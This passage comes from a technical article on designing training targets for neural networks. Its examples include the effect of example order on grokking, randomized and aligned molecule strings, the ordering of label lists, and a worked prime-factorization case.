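| One random order, repeated | Nearly all right | 99.5% by epoch 659 |
| Strided order, repeated | Nearly all right | 99.5% by epoch 487 |

When the examples were sorted by target value, the network performed at chance even on its training data, so it had failed to fit the data rather than memorized it. Each batch of 256 examples contained only eight or nine different answers. LeDoux argues that successive batches therefore pushed the network in conflicting directions.

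The reshuffled network fit its training data. It scored 0.30% on held-out sums, well above the 0.01% expected from guessing, but almost exactly what it would score by memorizing 0.3% of the addition table and looking up b + a when asked for a + b. The network may have learned that input order doesn't matter without learning to add.

In the strided order, the first number in the sum usually rises in steps of 99: 0, 99, 198 and so on, then 1, 100, 199. By epoch 3, the strongest wave in the network's representation of numbers had 101 cycles, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded to the nearest whole number. The same wave appeared with all six random seeds. No single training example contains this spacing, so the order of the examples influenced what the network learned.

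The repeated orders shortened the grokking delay, though LeDoux describes them as eliminating it. With the strided order, training accuracy reached 90% at about epoch 140, while test accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 200. LeDoux attributes this gap to an incomplete version of the general solution, not to memorization, because the relevant waves were already forming.

The evidence that repeated orders can work is fairly good for this task. The repeated random order succeeded with all six seeds and the strided order with five. But LeDoux ran the reshuffled and sorted orders with only one seed each. Repeating an order also keeps the same examples together in each batch, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the batches' sequence from the effect of their contents. Keeping the batches fixed but changing their sequence every epoch would help separate the two.

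The benefit was also much smaller with more data. For p = 97, with 26.5% of the table used for training, the network generalized with all three orders other than sorting by answer. Across five seeds, the repeated orders took about 9% fewer epochs than reshuffling when weight decay was strong, and up to 32% fewer when it was weak.

LeDoux acknowledges that modular arithmetic may be unusually favorable, because almost any fixed order of its numbers contains repeating patterns that a network can use to add. Results on this one task therefore give little reason to expect that repeating a random order would help with language or images, though they do show that example order can determine whether a network generalizes.

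## How should training targets be designed?

In most practical tasks, unlike in modular addition, designers can choose the target order. For example, researchers have trained networks on several ways of writing the same molecules as text.

### One molecule, many strings

SMILES is a notation for writing a molecule as a line of text by following its bonds from atom to atom. Letters stand for atoms, parentheses enclose side branches, and hydrogen is usually left out. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, has two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom in a row. Starting from the outer carbon gives CCO, starting from the oxygen gives OCC, and starting from the middle carbon gives C(C)O or C(O)C.

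These four strings are equivalent targets. *Pre-training Transformers for Molecular Property Prediction Using Reaction Prediction* (2022) describes two ways to choose among such strings. The first uses fixed rules that always give the same string for a molecule, called its canonical SMILES. The second starts at a random atom and takes random branches, which gives a randomized SMILES.

In *Randomized SMILES strings improve the quality of molecular generative models* (2019), Arús-Pous, Johansson and colleagues compared canonical, frozen and resampled strings. They trained LSTMs on molecules from GDB-13, a database of 975 million small molecules. The networks received no input and learned to produce similar molecules. They then drew two billion strings from each network and measured what share of the database appeared. Even a perfect generator would reach only 87.1%, because some draws repeat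 earlier ones.

| Training strings | 1 million molecules | 10,000 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 72.8% | 38.8% | 14.5% |
| Random, frozen | 78.2% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Random, resampled every epoch | 83.0% | 62.3% | 34.1% |

Networks trained on resampled random strings did better than those trained on frozen ones, as we would expect if resampling makes memorization harder. But frozen random strings also beat canonical ones, even though they contain arbitrary choices. Arús-Pous and colleagues suggest that a canonical form can give a network more to learn, because it has to learn the rules of that form as well as how to write valid molecules.

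Some random strings are also harder to learn than others. Coverage with resampling fell from 83.0% to 80.9% when the strings could include convoluted ones that the chemistry software normally avoids.

### When a network memorizes the molecules

Training on canonical strings of very few molecules can produce almost pure memorization. Kaushal, Teige and Penmatsa (2026), in *What to randomize matters*, trained a transformer with nine million parameters on 1,000 molecules, showing it each string about 1,280 times. Of the 10,000 strings it then generated, 99.8% were valid, which would look excellent by itself. But the strings contained only about 1,020 different molecules, including nearly all of the 1,000 training molecules.

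The strings were in SAFE, a notation that cuts a molecule into fragments and writes each one as a block. The order of the blocks can vary, as can the order of the atoms inside them. Kaushal and colleagues tested each kind of variation on 32,152 fixed strings, with the same number of strings for each molecule. They counted a generated molecule as clearly new if it was not a close copy of any training molecule.

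| What varied | Clearly new molecules per 10,000 strings | Training molecules reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (1,000 strings) | 15 | 99.98% |
| Atom order | 712 | 89.7% |
| Fragment order | 1,026 | 90.0% |
| Both | 6,977 | 55.3% |

A network can evidently learn many ways to write a molecule and still memorize the molecule. When only one kind of order varied, an average of 32 strings per molecule did little to prevent memorization. Ordinary randomized SMILES had the same weakness. In a separate comparison with 49,209 strings, a network trained on randomized SMILES produced 2,562 clearly new molecules but still reproduced 97.0% of the training set.

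The size of SAFE's advantage is less certain. A SAFE string that is missing one end of a bond between fragments decodes into separate molecules, and the researchers kept the largest. Some of the new molecules may therefore be pieces of failed strings, which would fit the networks' tendency to produce molecules lighter than those they were trained on.

The choice between canonical and random strings mattered much less with more data. *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?* (2026) compares models trained for several passes on about 12 million molecules, using either the same canonical string for each molecule on every pass or a new random one. The models did about equally well on later tasks, though those trained on random strings did slightly better on two benchmarks.

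Training on one form may still make a model depend on that form. *MolecularIQ* (2026) reports that language models answer questions about molecules less accurately when the input SMILES is randomized, and attributes this to memorized patterns in the text. Accuracy may also drop because randomized strings are harder to read.

### Aligning the output with the input

In reaction prediction, the network also has an input, and the target can follow its order. Retrosynthesis is the task of working out which molecules could react to make a given product. For example, acetic acid and ethanol react to make ethyl acetate, a common solvent. A dot separates the two reactants:

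| String | SMILES |
|---|---|
| Input: ethyl acetate | CCOC(C)=O |
| Canonical target | CC(=O)O.CCO |
| Root-aligned target | CCO.C(C)(=O)O |

Root-aligned SMILES start each reactant from an atom that corresponds to the starting point in the product. In this example, the aligned target needs four insertions into the input: a dot, two parentheses and an O. The dot marks where the molecule splits, and the O is the atom to add. The canonical target needs seven edits, several of which only rearrange atoms that the reaction does not change.

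Alignment also reduces the ambiguity that random variation adds to the targets. If we choose random starting atoms for the product and the reactants separately, the same input string can have many targets, and the network has to spread its probability over them. If we instead choose a random start for the product and align the reactants with it, the input string determines where each reactant starts. The training examples still vary, but there is much less uncertainty about which form to write.

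The benefit of alignment is large on USPTO-50K, a standard collection of about 50,000 reactions from patents. With one string per reaction, a transformer trained on canonical strings had the recorded reactants among its top ten answers for 67.3% of new products, compared with 76.2% for one trained on aligned strings. Increasing the training strings per reaction from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy from 73.7% to 69.3% without alignment, but raised it from 82.4% to 83.0% with alignment. Canonical targets have a fixed form too, so the first comparison shows that a fixed form matters less than a form the network can easily derive from the input.

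Recent systems still rely on alignment. *RETROSPECT* (Pappala, Sathyanarayana and colleagues, 2026) wrote each training reaction in 20 ways, 16 of them aligned and four random. About 71% of the reactions had two reactants, which could come in either order. *RETROSPECT* sorted the reactants in the random versions and kept the input's order in the aligned ones.

In a test on 15,000 reactions, adding mostly aligned strings raised the accuracy of the first answer from 36.6% to 45.8%. Making the network larger had added only 1.6 points. However, the baseline had five strings per reaction, so some of the gain may have come from using more strings.

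*Copy-Augmented Representation for Structure Invariant Template-Free Retrosynthesis* (2025) reports a smaller effect. Guidance on how the two strings align raised the accuracy of the first answer from 53.8% to 55.2%, and the share of cases with a correct answer among the first three from 71.9% to 77.6%. That network could also copy parts of its input, so the guidance probably helped less.

General language models also do better when the output stays close to the input. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, got every question right at its highest setting on reactions that only replace a bromine atom with oxygen, but scored 18% on a reaction that requires more changes to the string. The test had only five questions per type of reaction, and the second reaction may also involve harder chemistry.

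### Lists of labels

A list of labels usually has nothing in the input to align with, so its order must be chosen another way. In 2022, *Conditional set generation using Seq2seq models* proposed deriving the order from how often labels occur together.

The method first finds pairs of labels that appear together more than twice as often as they would by chance. Suppose that, in 10,000 documents, "joy" appears in 100, "pride" in 400 and both in 90. By chance, they would appear together in only four. Of the documents labeled "joy", 90% are also labeled "pride", but only 22.5% of those labeled "pride" are also labeled "joy". Writing "joy" first therefore makes the next label easier to predict.

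The method fixes the order of a pair if one of these probabilities is more than three times the other. By Bayes' rule,

P(pride | joy) / P(joy | pride) = P(pride) / P(joy)

so this amounts to putting the rarer of two related labels first when the other is more than three times as common. Unrelated labels can come in any order. For each example, the method then draws a few orders that satisfy all these constraints.

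It also puts the number of labels at the start of the target. The paper's reasoning is that a model with a stated size is less likely to write too many labels. The table separates the two changes, using F1 scores for the pretrained model BART:

| Targets | Emotions | Types of entities | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, no size | 23.4 | 44.6 | 15.6 |
| Informative orders, no size | 23.3 | 48.0 | 15.8 |
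| Random order, size first | 26.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 |
| Informative orders, size first | 30.0 | 53.5 | 26.7 |

Stating the size helped more than changing the order. On emotions and news topics, informative orders made almost no difference unless the size came first. Putting the most frequent labels first, a common choice, scored only 19.0 on emotions even with the size stated. On entities, a common failure with that order was that the model wrote "person" for every input.

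The order of labels can also matter without any training. Arranging the labels in 24 prompt examples by this method, rather than randomly, raised GPT-3's score from 34 to 39.5 on entities and from 14.5 to 16.5 on emotions.

Later work suggests why stating the size might help. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) examined the probabilities that Llama 3 models gave to each label as they wrote lists. The probabilities were usually similar whether the model was about to stop or continue. Larger and fine-tuned models gave nearly all the probability to one label at each step. In one emotion dataset, the second most probable label at the first step was not the next label in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model.

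Ma and colleagues conclude that these probabilities do not measure the model's confidence in each label. One reason to expect this is that the probabilities also depend on target order. If the targets are in alphabetical order, a perfect model that has found "anger" and "sadness" gives "sadness" almost no probability at the first step, because "anger" has to come first. If the order is random, it gives each of them 50%. Training a separate output for each label is a better way to get confidence scores, and it also removes the question of order. On a dataset about moral values, BERT, a much smaller model fine-tuned as a classifier, had an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.69 for the lists from a fine-tuned Llama 3.

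How much order matters also depends on the model. In Yang and colleagues' tests on toxic comments, reversing the usual order lowered accuracy by 0.2 points for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 1.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 5.3 points for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### A worked example: prime factors

Suppose we train a transformer to read a number and write its prime factors. The number 60 equals 2 × 2 × 3 × 5. Four factors have 4! = 24 arrangements, but swapping the two 2s changes nothing, so there are 12 distinct correct targets. The predictions in the last column are untested.

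| Order | Target for 60 | Needed before the first factor | Prediction (untested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending | 2 2 3 5 | The smallest prime factor | Learns numbers with small factors first |
| Descending | 5 3 2 2 | The largest prime factor | Learns more slowly, with most errors in the first factor |
| Frozen arbitrary | 3 2 5 2 in every epoch | All the factors, plus a stored order for training examples | Memorizes orders if examples repeat often |
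| Resampled | 3 2 5 2, then 2 5 3 2, and so on | The probability of each possible first factor | Finds small factors but learns more slowly than with ascending order |

Ascending order is the best starting point, because the smallest prime factor is usually easy to find. For 73% of whole numbers, it is 2, 3 or 5. You can tell from the last digit whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, and from the sum of its digits whether it is divisible by 3. In descending order, the network usually has to divide out the smaller factors before it can write anything. For 996 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 83, it has to compute 996 ÷ 12 before it can write 83.

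If the order of the factors is resampled, the first factor of 60 should be 2 half the time, 3 a quarter of the time, and 5 a quarter of the time. For other numbers, many training targets will start with a large factor that the network cannot find yet. But varied orders might help the network recover after it skips a factor, as they do in object detection.

Ascending order still leaves out useful information. After writing 2 for 996, the network needs 498 to continue, but 498 is not in the target. We can add what remains after each division:

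2 → 498, 2 → 249, 3 → 83, 83 → 1

In short division, each step depends mainly on the latest remainder. The first digit of the result comes first, so the target can use the usual digit order and doesn't need to be reversed as in addition.

Stating the number of prime factors first would probably hurt, although stating the number of labels first helped with labeling. A network can often estimate how many labels a text needs, but counting prime factors generally requires finding them. The count also isn't needed to mark the end of the output, because the final 1 already does.

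This format may allow a shortcut. In the last step, the network can copy 83 from what it has just written, which works only because 83 is prime. A network that learned to divide out 2, 3 and 5 and treat whatever is left as prime would be wrong about 49 = 7 × 7 and 91 = 7 × 13, but right about 78% of the numbers from 2 to 1,000. A test on random numbers could make it seem to have almost fully learned factoring.

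The test set should therefore include many products of two primes of similar size, such as 8633 = 89 × 97. To factor 8633 by trial division, the network has to try 24 primes, and changing the order of the two factors does not help. Writing out the failed divisions would give it more steps for the search. A small network may be unable to give the factors directly, as was the GPT-2 model that Papadopoulos and colleagues trained on such products.

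To compare the four orders, we would train on the same numbers for each, record training accuracy, and accept the factors in any order when scoring answers. Primes and powers of primes make a good control because their factors have only one order. The closest existing test is the greatest common divisor task from Yang and colleagues, where the best digit order was hundreds, units, tens. That test varied the order of digits within a single number, so it provides little evidence about how to order a list of factors.

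### A short procedure

The same reasoning can guide the design of other targets.

1. List the equivalent targets, including every part whose order or form can vary. The SAFE experiments show why, since varying either fragments or atoms alone left most of the memorization in place. This step fails if the forms are not truly equivalent. Treating synthesizer oscillators as interchangeable, for instance, hurt when each had its own frequency band.

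2. Remove arbitrary choices with a fixed rule, preferably one that follows the input, or resample them. Root alignment is the best evidence for following the input, and the GDB-13 results favor resampling over freezing. A fixed rule can fail when a few examples repeat many times, or when the elements are points or boxes, for which a matching loss works better. Resampling can fail when training is short or when some orders are much harder than others.

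3. Put first what the network can compute from the input and the tokens before it. Reversed addition supports this. But the rule may leave many orders open, and Sato and colleagues found that these can give very different results. An automatic search can help choose among them, though early loss sometimes favors a bad order.

4. Check for tokens that the network can copy or look up from the correct prefix. In the path-star task, such tokens hid a network's failure to learn the first step, so that step needs its own score. Removing the easy tokens may not be enough, because the network may also need easier examples to learn from.

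5. Test on hard cases that are rare in the training data, and report training accuracy alongside the results. Long carry chains exposed networks that did well on random sums. This step depends on knowing what makes a case hard, which is much less clear for an essay or a summary than for a sum.

### Do these choices affect large models more broadly?

Most of the evidence comes from small networks trained on one task, and the gains tend to be smaller in larger pretrained models. In *Conditional set generation using Seq2seq models*, combining informative orders with a stated size raised BART's scores by 6.6 to 11.1 points, but raised the 11-billion-parameter T5's scores by only 3.1 to 3.4. T5 started with much higher scores on emotions and news topics, so it had less room to improve there. Neither result measures how much order matters for the much larger models of 2026.

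These experiments also measured performance only on the trained task or closely related ones. They did not test whether target order changes other behavior, such as how honestly a model answers questions or whether it reasons carefully before reaching a conclusion. Training a model to state its conclusion first could plausibly affect how it handles unfamiliar problems, but experiments on sums, molecules and labels cannot establish this.

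To test this directly, researchers could fine-tune two copies of one large model on the same explanations, with the conclusion first for one copy and last for the other, and compare the copies on unrelated tasks. Writing the conclusion last also gives a model more tokens in which to work it out. The researchers would therefore need to test both copies with the same answer format, to separate a lasting change in behavior from the benefit of extra computation.
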